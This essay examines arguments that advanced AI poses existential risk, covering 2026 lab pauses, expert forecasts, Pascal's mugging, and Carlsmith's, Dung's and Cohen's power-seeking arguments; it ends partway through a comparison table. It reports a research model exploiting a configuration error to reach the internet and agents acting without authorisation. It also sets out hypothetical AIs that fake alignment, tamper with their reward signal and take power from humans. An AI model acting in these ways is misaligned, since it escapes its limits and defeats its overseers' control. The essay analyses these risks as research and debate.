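*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* predicts that AI will bring more change in a short time than our species has ever seen. The essay argues that such change would be hard to steer because many powerful parties with different interests will be involved, including countries, companies and perhaps the AIs themselves, and because the technology will be very new.

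Nobody steered the industrial revolution either. It brought child labour and choking smoke, but most people were eventually much better off. Change that is hard to steer can therefore still end well, and the essay claims only that a very bad outcome is possible. Its conclusion is weaker than Flint's, which is that the risk will rise by default.

The evidence on how fast things are changing is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, explains that he came to favour slowing down because he thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He attributes this mainly to AI now helping to build the next generation of AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organisation METR, add that the capabilities that matter for AI research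 are getting harder to measure.

The writer Ramez Naam disagrees with the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. By his figures, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied. If Naam is right, the premise about unprecedented change looks doubtful. Flint's argument would be weakened less, because it requires only steady improvement over years or decades.

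### Is anyone choosing the pace?

A large gain in power might be safe if people took it slowly enough, but in 2021 Flint saw no sign that they were doing so. Companies seemed to be deploying machine learning as fast as supply and demand would take it, which is the rate to expect if nobody is coordinating. He asks readers to imagine nuclear weapons spreading at the rate set by ordinary economic incentives. The rate those incentives set could turn out to be the wisest one, but that would be a strange coincidence.

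As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 that nobody is choosing a safe rate. She thinks a deliberately chosen rate would match the economic one 5% of the time, and an unchosen rate would match it 95% of the time. When she sees that the actual rate matches the economic one, her credence that nobody is choosing should rise to 0.95.

One objection is that safety need not involve going slowly. Airlines buy as many aircraft as they can fill, and flying is safe because of inspections, training and strict rules. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes the former US security official Nick Reese, who would like AI companies to judge success as airlines do and says we tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. Flint accepts that people may be taking other precautions, but asks why a civilisation able to choose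 a safer rate would not also choose it.

In 2026, some companies did slow down. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". By Thanksgiving the company had released a new model, Astra 6.2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*.

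Anthropic went further in one respect, because it said no incident had prompted its delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

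Outsiders have no good way to check whether Anthropic really paused pretraining for six weeks. The newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November as usual. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought somebody would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover.

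The pauses may also fit economic incentives better than they seem to. Carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes partly to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it had commercial reasons to get the agents under control. Anthropic would lose a lot of money if someone stole its weights. Nobody can observe how fast these companies would have gone if they had cared only about profit.

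Still, Flint's description of 2021 no longer quite fits, because at least some companies now seem willing to go slower than they could and to accept some loss. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Flint had allowed for a gap between the actual rate and the economic one, and said it might only mean haphazard regulation on top of haphazard development. Short pauses by individual companies are easy to explain without any coordination, so the person with a credence of 0.95 should not change it much.

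She also has more direct evidence than Flint had, because the people building AI say that nobody controls the pace of its development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately set the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. OpenAI says that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

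In September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). AI capabilities and spending showed little sign of a slowdown that autumn. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, above both the previous record of 169 and the earlier trend. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft spent $207 billion on AI investment between July and September, up from $113 billion a year before (Business Standard, *AI capex boom*, 2026). They kept to their spending plans even as investors sold their shares (Love and Soper, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, 2026). One high score proves little, and delays to training would show up only in later models, so it is too early to say that the pauses had no effect.

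Governments have not set a pace for AI development either. Six US companies signed a White House accord on AI in September, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern board committees, auditors and internal controls, and none limits the speed of development. Canada, France, four other countries and ten companies signed a separate declaration on AI safety in Paris, but the United States and China did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

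Flint thought the most likely explanation was that people either do not know which pace would be best or cannot agree to keep to it. The first problem would remain even if every company were willing to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a halt and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The forecaster Eli Lifland replied the next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He argues that the US lead over China is far too short for that, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

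## Is uncertainty about a high-stakes technology enough to justify concern?

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe. Most readers can't tell which of them is right, and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that this kind of uncertainty is itself a reason for concern. In January 2026 he published *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, subtitled *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. It has four premises:

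1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing in principle prevents it, and nobody should count on politics to stop it. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, gradual disempowerment is a highly credible concern.
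4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, which call for urgent investigation and spending on precautions. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident of surviving easily counts as such a risk.

Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures. He does not say which measures, because he is addressing people who say that AI safety is not worth discussing.

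The first three premises are empirical claims about what will or might happen, while the fourth is a decision-theoretic claim about what to do about a risk of a given size. Chappell says that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell which kind of premise they reject. Suppose one town councillor says a bridge is sound, and another says it has a small chance of falling but inspections cost too much. More evidence of corrosion might persuade the first councillor, but the second has already allowed for some corrosion.

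The first premise is also stronger than the argument needs. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is "just a matter of time" can still give it a 1% chance in the next decade, which is all the fourth premise requires.

### Agnosticism about the size of the risk

Chappell had already defended a position he called x-risk agnosticism ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). One could estimate the chance of a global catastrophe this century by noting that humanity has never wiped itself out, by deferring to experts on each danger, or by judging the arguments directly. Chappell doesn't know which method is best, so he gives some credence to each, including those that produce alarming estimates.

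Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives 90% credence to a method that puts the risk at 0.01%, and 10% to a method that puts it at 10%. Her overall estimate is 0.009% + 1% ≈ 1%. Nearly all of it comes from the method she thinks is probably wrong. To bring the estimate close to zero, she would have to be almost certain that the second method is wrong.

Chappell leans towards about 1% and considers anything from 0.1% to 5% reasonable, though he calls these figures basically made up. He compares the case to a nuclear power station. He thinks any given reactor has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing catastrophically in his lifetime, but he still wants it to have safety engineers. He rejects the view, though, that society should put nearly everything it has into preventing catastrophe.

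The 1% here differs from the 1% in *The Basic Argument*, which is the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause this century. Here it is the chance that superintelligence arrives soon, whether or not its arrival would be a catastrophe.

### From the chance of superintelligence to the chance of catastrophe

If we leave aside disasters that weaker AI might cause, then

probability of catastrophe = probability of superintelligence × probability of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives.

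Chappell gives a figure only for the first factor. For the second, he says that we can't be confident of survival, which is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. A person who puts humanity's chance of survival at 50% is not confident, and her total risk is 1% × 50% = 0.5%. A person who puts it at 99% may not call herself confident either, since few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. Her total risk is 1% × 1% = 0.01%, fifty times smaller.

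To test whether the conclusion holds at both values, suppose that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that a programme of research and precautions could cut the risk by a hundredth, and that society will pay $1 million to save a life. All three assumptions are crude, and whether any programme could cut the risk that much is a separate question.

| Chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives | Total risk, with a 1% chance of arrival | Expected lives saved by the programme | Worth paying |
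|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 400,000 | $400 billion |
| 10% | 0.1% | 80,000 | $80 billion |
| 1% | 0.01% | 8,000 | $8 billion |
| 0.001% | 0.00001% | 8 | $8 million |

Society should take a risk of either 0.5% or 0.01% seriously, even without counting future generations. But $8 billion would pay for a large research programme, while $400 billion could justify changes to the whole industry. The argument therefore supports doing something but says almost nothing about how much. Whether Chappell's conclusion can use the word "urgent" depends on the second factor, and he hasn't argued for any particular value of it.

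The person in the bottom row, however, who puts survival at 99.999%, *is* confident, so she rejects the second premise. One of Chappell's readers held a view like this, guessing that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is 1 in 10 million. This reader still agreed there should be some investigation and some precautions, but did not consider more of them urgent.

### Is a 1% chance in the next decade too high?

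The longest exchange under Chappell's essay was about the first factor. A critic argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any one of them should start far below 1% and rise only with evidence. The critic saw hardly any such evidence, because today's language models can't assess their own abilities and efficiently learn the ones they lack.

To start this low, the critic must think either that superintelligence could take many thousands of years to arrive or that it will probably never come. If it were certain to arrive within a thousand years and every decade were equally likely, each decade would have a 1% chance.

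Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that follows surprising progress, when a fair number of experts think it could be close, than in a decade before any such signs. The critic answered that early progress is a poor guide to how soon a technology will arrive. In 1843, Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's proposed mechanical computer could do. The field must have seemed to be moving quickly then, but ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer, took another hundred years.

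According to Chappell, Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would soon hit a hurdle and still have allowed a 1% chance that it would not. He suggests imagining a list, made at the end of history, of the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He finds it incredible to deny that the present would be on the list. This test yields 1% only if superintelligence does eventually arrive and each of the hundred periods is equally likely to produce it. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that it never arrives would get 0.5%.

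The critic also said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that superintelligence is the most extreme progress imaginable. The evidence a claim requires depends on how much credence one is asked to give it. Suppose a person starts with a credence of 0.1% that superintelligence is coming this decade, and thinks the recent progress was ten times as likely if it is coming as if it isn't. Her credence should rise to about 1%. To reach 50%, she would need evidence about a thousand times as likely if it is coming. Chappell asks only for the first increase, so fairly ordinary evidence may be enough, unless she started far below 0.1%.

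Another commenter reached a similar figure by starting with a 25% chance over a century, which is 2.5% per decade if divided evenly. Even if the next decade's chance is only a fifth of that, it is 0.5%, which the commenter thought was worth worrying about.

### Which believers deserve deference?

One participant in the thread argued that a person should move some way towards the views of credible people who disagree with her, because her own judgement of their arguments could be wrong. The critic preferred to assess the arguments and ignore who made them.

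A third participant thought it makes sense to defer to climate scientists, who are an expert community, but not to people who believe in alien spacecraft, even though many of them are clever and have read a lot. The participant then raised Hinduism, which has about 1.2 billion followers, including far more professors and scientists than believe in near-term AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work). If widespread belief and high stakes are enough to justify a 1% credence, people should apparently give Hindu metaphysics at least that much.

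The reply was that religious claims conflict fairly directly with a scientific view of the world, and near-term AGI does not. Large companies are also trying to build AGI and have made striking advances, and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio take the possibility seriously. The respondent expected the companies to lie to some degree about their prospects, but did not think that made their views worthless.

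This answers the comparison for the first factor, because the companies' results are some evidence about what they can build. They are much weaker evidence about whether humanity would survive it. Deferring to experts on this second factor means relying on their judgement about superintelligence, which nobody has observed.

The participant who mentioned Hinduism also complained that a 2% forecast is unfalsifiable, since a person who said 2% should expect a decade without AGI. That is true of any single forecast. Someone who gives 2% to each of five hundred unrelated events can be checked, because about ten of them should happen, but superintelligence will arrive only once or not at all.

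### When experts expect human-level AI

Most published forecasts give AGI far more than a 1% chance. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

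Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The panel may also have underestimated the speed of AI progress. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person three to four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure in May, before the survey closed.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, describes a larger survey that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2059 in the 2022 survey. Asked when all occupations could be automated, however, they answered 2098. Nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap between the answers to these similar-sounding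 questions.

Company leaders give earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

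All these forecasts are about AGI or something like it, while Chappell's premise is about superintelligence, which might follow AGI within months or take decades. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey about both, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. 22% of them thought AGI already existed, and only 6% thought superintelligence did. Another 21% expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25. The sample is small, and the researchers can't all mean the same thing by AGI if one in five thinks it is already here while others expect it in 2050. Still, anyone who puts the probability of superintelligence in the next decade well below 1% disagrees with a lot of the people who study AI.

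### What experts say about the second factor

The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), comes closer to the second factor. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks by 2030, and at 1% and 2% if progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. Multiplying Chappell's 1% by 10% as the second factor gives a total risk of 0.1%. The survey question doesn't match the second factor exactly, because most such catastrophes would leave survivors, and humanity could also lose control of its future without mass deaths.

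In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI progress causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This figure already includes the chance that superintelligence arrives, so it would be a mistake to multiply by that chance again. Portfolio also notes that only 10% of invited researchers responded, and that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

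People may not have stable views about such small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the same institute, in which respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. This change in wording makes a bigger difference than moving from the top row of the table above to the bottom.

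It also casts some doubt on Chappell's 1% figure. A person who thinks in whole percentages may treat 1% as the smallest number available and use it to mean "almost nothing".

### Pascal's mugging

The standard objection to arguments from small probabilities is Pascal's mugging, a problem that Yudkowsky named after Blaise Pascal. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet, which holds $100, and promises to use magic to pay you back a thousand trillion dollars tomorrow. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion. One trillionth of a thousand trillion dollars is $1,000, so the exchange looks profitable. If you lower the probability further, he can promise more. Someone who always maximises expected value (the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability) seems bound to hand over the wallet.

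One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, lists three proposed cutoffs: about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from Émile Borel, and 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶) from Bradley Monton. A total risk of 0.5% or 0.01% is above all three, while a risk of 1 in 10 million is below the first two.

However, in the mugging you act because of the small chance that handing over the wallet *makes a difference*. If a programme cuts a 0.01% risk by a hundredth, the chance that it prevents a catastrophe is 1 in a million, which equals Borel's cutoff. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, point out that people routinely act on such odds. Driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt.

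For a single donor or researcher, the chance of making a difference is much smaller still, but it makes more sense to apply Borel's cutoff to the whole policy than to each small contribution to it. Driving five miles, for example, carries a risk of around 1 in 100 million, which is below the cutoff, but a driver who ignored that risk on every short trip would never wear a seat belt.

The Pascal's mugging objection applies when an argument relies on enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability. Thorstad discusses the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who supposes a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. Lowering extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ would then create 10²⁸ extra lives in expectation, and a defender of the argument could answer almost any objection to the probability by naming a larger population. Chappell's argument doesn't rely on stakes this large, because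 the 8 billion people alive now are enough to justify concern.

### Can anyone just assign 1%?

Thorstad objects to where the probabilities come from. He uses the term "nontrivial probability gambit" for answering the charge that a claim lacks evidence by saying that it deserves a probability of at least 1%, and that 1% is all the argument requires. He was responding to *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) and to the claim that the next few centuries are unusually dangerous and the time after them will be very safe. But *The Basic Argument* gets its 1% in a similar way, from what "reasonable uncertainty" allows.

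Thorstad points out that anyone can invent high-stakes claims, such as that everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give this claim less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance. At most a hundred mutually exclusive claims can each have a 1% probability, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. He also raises the "many gods" objection to Pascal's argument for believing in God, which is that some other god might punish exactly the people whom Pascal's God rewards.

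Chappell answered that the carols are far less credible than the claim he was defending. He said his numbers were meant to illustrate expected value for readers with a starting point similar to his, and he had already allowed for rival possibilities that cancel out the high stakes. So both philosophers agree that someone has to compare how plausible the claims are. People have at least begun to do this for the arrival of superintelligence, by measuring progress and repeating surveys. There is much less evidence for any particular estimate of what would happen after it arrives.

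AI also has a much more serious rival possibility than the carols. Superintelligence might prevent a catastrophe, for example by helping to stop an engineered pandemic, and more people would then die if it were delayed. This counts more against halting AI than against investigating it, since research into the dangers would be useful in either case.

### Cowen and Alexander on unpredictability

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks uncertainty should make people calmer. In March 2023 he published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which the Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He wrote that nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw the scientific revolution or the wars of religion, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty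 unlikely. He thinks people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything could go wrong than how a new society would work.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, *Marginal Revolution*). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, people wouldn't conclude that it was safe just because they didn't know what to expect. Alexander couldn't tell what the strong version of Cowen's argument was, so he considered three possible versions.

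The first is that new technologies have hardly ever threatened humanity, so it takes a strong case to raise the estimated risk from a very low starting point. Alexander replies that the starting point depends on what one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has wiped out humanity, but by his count a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and the predecessor died out each time. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%. Choosing between them requires an argument, which he says Cowen hasn't given.

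Extinction doesn't have a 1% chance just because it is one of a hundred listed outcomes, since anyone can make the list longer. The aliens could want to study us, trade with us or convert us, but adding fifty more harmless motives wouldn't make their ship any safer. A lack of proof doesn't make the risk zero either. Alexander recalls doctors saying early in 2020 that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

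His own estimate was a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction. He asked for Cowen's, since "distant possibility" might mean 1% or 10%. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about an AI catastrophe before 2050, some put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Declining to give an estimate is honest, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on safety, and spending nothing only makes sense if the risk is very low.

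Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make anything safe. A reply in the LessWrong thread *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* adds that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. But Alexander doesn't address Cowen's other main argument, that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are. Cowen also says that AI brings large benefits, may help with other existential risks, and would otherwise come from China. If he is right, a dangerous technology could still be worth building, but that gives no reason to think the risk is small.

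Cowen is also closer to Chappell than he seems. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it, which is a kind of investigation and precaution, but he opposed slowing down. According to *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued in a podcast that May that the people who expect AI to destroy mankind need a more convincing case and are too willing to give power to the state.

### The opposite mistake

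Unpredictability isn't evidence of danger either. Alexander says that if you know nothing at all about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it 50%. This rule can't tell us how likely "superintelligence would wipe us out" is, because it would also give 50% to "superintelligence would make us all flourish" and 50% to "superintelligence would leave us alone", and three outcomes that exclude one another can't add up to 150%. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which was also the problem with the list of a hundred. Alexander doesn't make this mistake, because he says his 33% comes from thinking about the question a lot.

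Uncertainty gives people a reason to move away from extreme estimates. Chappell cites work by Ord and colleagues showing that when an argument yields a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is flawed may matter more than that probability. Suppose a model's estimate of the risk is 0.001%, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.1%, a hundred times the model's estimate.

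The same reasoning lowers high estimates. Suppose a long argument puts the risk at 90%, there is a 30% chance that it contains a mistake, and the risk would be 5% if it does. The total falls to 64.5%. Both examples depend on an estimate of the risk if the argument fails, 1% or 5%, which can't be derived from uncertainty alone. A better estimate of the second factor requires an account of what a superintelligence would probably do.

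## What must a reader accept to believe that AI systems will seek power?

The best-known prediction about very capable AI is that it would seek power over people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, splits the case for this prediction into six premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith considered only the years up to 2070, because many of his readers should live to find out whether he was right.

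Joe Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware), which need not be superintelligent. An APS system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes plans in pursuit of objectives, and it models the world accurately enough to predict how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

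Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The short labels come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a critique of the argument.

| Premise | What it asserts about the years to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People will be able to build APS systems at a cost they can afford. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% | 52% |
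| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking | Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and together do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
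| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is an overall risk of about 5%. The 40% for disempowerment is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AI would take over if power-seeking AI had already done as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas.

He was least sure how hard alignment would be. A *fully* aligned system would not misbehave in any situation that physics allows, and he expected such a system to be very hard to build. But people only need a system that behaves well in the situations it meets. Developers can limit what a system can do and where they use it, and they can train hard against any power-seeking they observe. A system could get around this by pretending to be aligned, but it would have to care about being deployed and hide its pretence from people looking for it.

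The power-seeking premise gets a higher probability because the earlier premises already make it more likely. If unsafe systems are easier to build than safe ones and still tempting to use, one of the many developers will probably use one. The 35% chance that the premise is false comes mainly from the possibility that smaller failures would warn people first, and from companies' strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

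Carlsmith did not want readers to put much weight on the overall probability. It ranged from about 1% with optimistic numbers for each premise to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI could explain only part of that rise, because treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his other four numbers gives 9.9%. He also calls the overall probability a lower bound, because AI could seize power without every premise being true, and *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that splitting the risk into premises may push estimates too low.

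### Why an AI might want power

An AI that tries to make money on the stock market and picks the wrong shares is incompetent but not misaligned, because it is trying to do what its designers wanted. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company.

An AI can be misaligned without seeking power. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI that runs an electrical grid sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the AI isn't breaking into other computers or stopping engineers from correcting it. Existential risk comes from systems that do seek power in such ways. Carlsmith expects most misaligned planners to do so in some situations, because a strategically aware planner can see that power would be useful, an argument known as instrumental convergence.

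OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a virtual space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. So training can lead AIs to seize resources even when nobody directly rewards them for it. However, nobody was trying to prevent this behavior, and a ramp is useful only until the round ends.

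Seeking power is also much easier than getting it. An AI that hacks well still has to beat the defences of its time, which other AI systems may help run. New technology often needs laboratories and factories, which are hard to hide. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't require one AI to defeat everybody. Humans could lose power to many AIs together, just as chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them even though no single human rules the world.

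In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. An AI could, for example, have a lot of money, which is a kind of power, while people still ran the world. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. A reader could therefore accept that AI systems will seek power but reject the next premise, that humans would be disempowered as a result.

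### Three other versions of the argument

Thorstad points to a related argument that the philosopher Leonard Dung published in 2024. Dung's version is deductively valid, and runs roughly as follows:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
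5. If it tries, it will succeed.

The last step is almost true by definition, although it looks like the boldest, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. Doubts about whether humans could fight back therefore count against the first premise, whereas Carlsmith covers them in a separate premise. Dung invites readers to supply their own probabilities. A reader who gives each of the first four premises 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, and treats the fifth as certain gets 41% for the conclusion.

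Dung also relies heavily on the number of developers. As computers get cheaper and ideas spread, many companies and governments will be able to build such AI, and only one of them has to get alignment wrong. This makes the third premise easier to accept but the first harder to apply, because an AI that could have defeated humanity on its own might fail in a world that already contains many well-behaved systems of the same strength. Dung discusses this possibility but thinks it depends on too many optimistic assumptions, including that a responsible developer gets there first.

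*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from AI systems trained with a reward signal that people send when they like the results. Suppose a box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the AI as a reward. The AI could conclude that its reward depends on the number on the box or on whatever number the camera sees, since both explanations fit everything that has happened so far. To find out which is right, the AI can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the AI has learned that it can get the maximum reward without improving anything in the world.

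The paper argues that this ends in catastrophe if six assumptions hold. In rough terms, a sufficiently advanced AI

- thinks of explanations for what it observes at least as well as people do;
- weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly;
- has no strong bias against the explanation that the signal itself is what counts;
- can test the two explanations cheaply;
- has some way of taking control of the signal; and
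- can beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

An AI like this would try to keep its signal safe from interference for as long as possible. It could always add a little more energy or protection, and people need some of the same resources to stay alive.

In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen added up the chances of the different ways humanity might survive such AI, using numbers he considered optimistic. He gave 48% to governments or smaller groups stopping anyone from building the dangerous kind, 3% to nobody being careless, and 10% to at least one assumption reliably failing. These add up to 61%, leaving at least a 39% chance of catastrophe if people develop AGI by 2070.

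The 10% matters a great deal, because a reader who puts it at 40% gets a risk of 9% from the same calculation. One reason to raise it is that AI might not try to get reward at all. Critics told Cohen that a system trained by reward could learn to do its tasks without pursuing reward, much as people don't spend their lives trying to maximise their dopamine. He replied with the example of an AI that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and gets only 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what produces the score and then pursue that. He also thinks people are a poor comparison, because evolution gave them desires that they never learned from rewards. His reply is convincing for an AI that has to learn new games from their scores, but less so for a system that learned most of what it knows from human writing and may already have a good idea of what its users want.

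In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make the most confident of these arguments. They say that developers grow AI systems rather than designing them, and so can't choose the systems' preferences. Evolution favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners with hardly any energy. In their view, training would similarly leave a superintelligence with preferences that matched its developers' wishes only in training. It could satisfy these preferences better by using the Earth's resources for something other than people, and it would win any conflict with them. Developers could not learn from the first failure because it would kill everyone.

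| | What kind of AI | Why its aims go wrong | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | One or many APS systems | Developers can't fully control or check its objectives. | About 5% by 2070, later over 10% |
| Dung | AI that would defeat humanity if it tried | Goals are hard to specify and instil, and many developers must succeed. | Left to the reader's probabilities |
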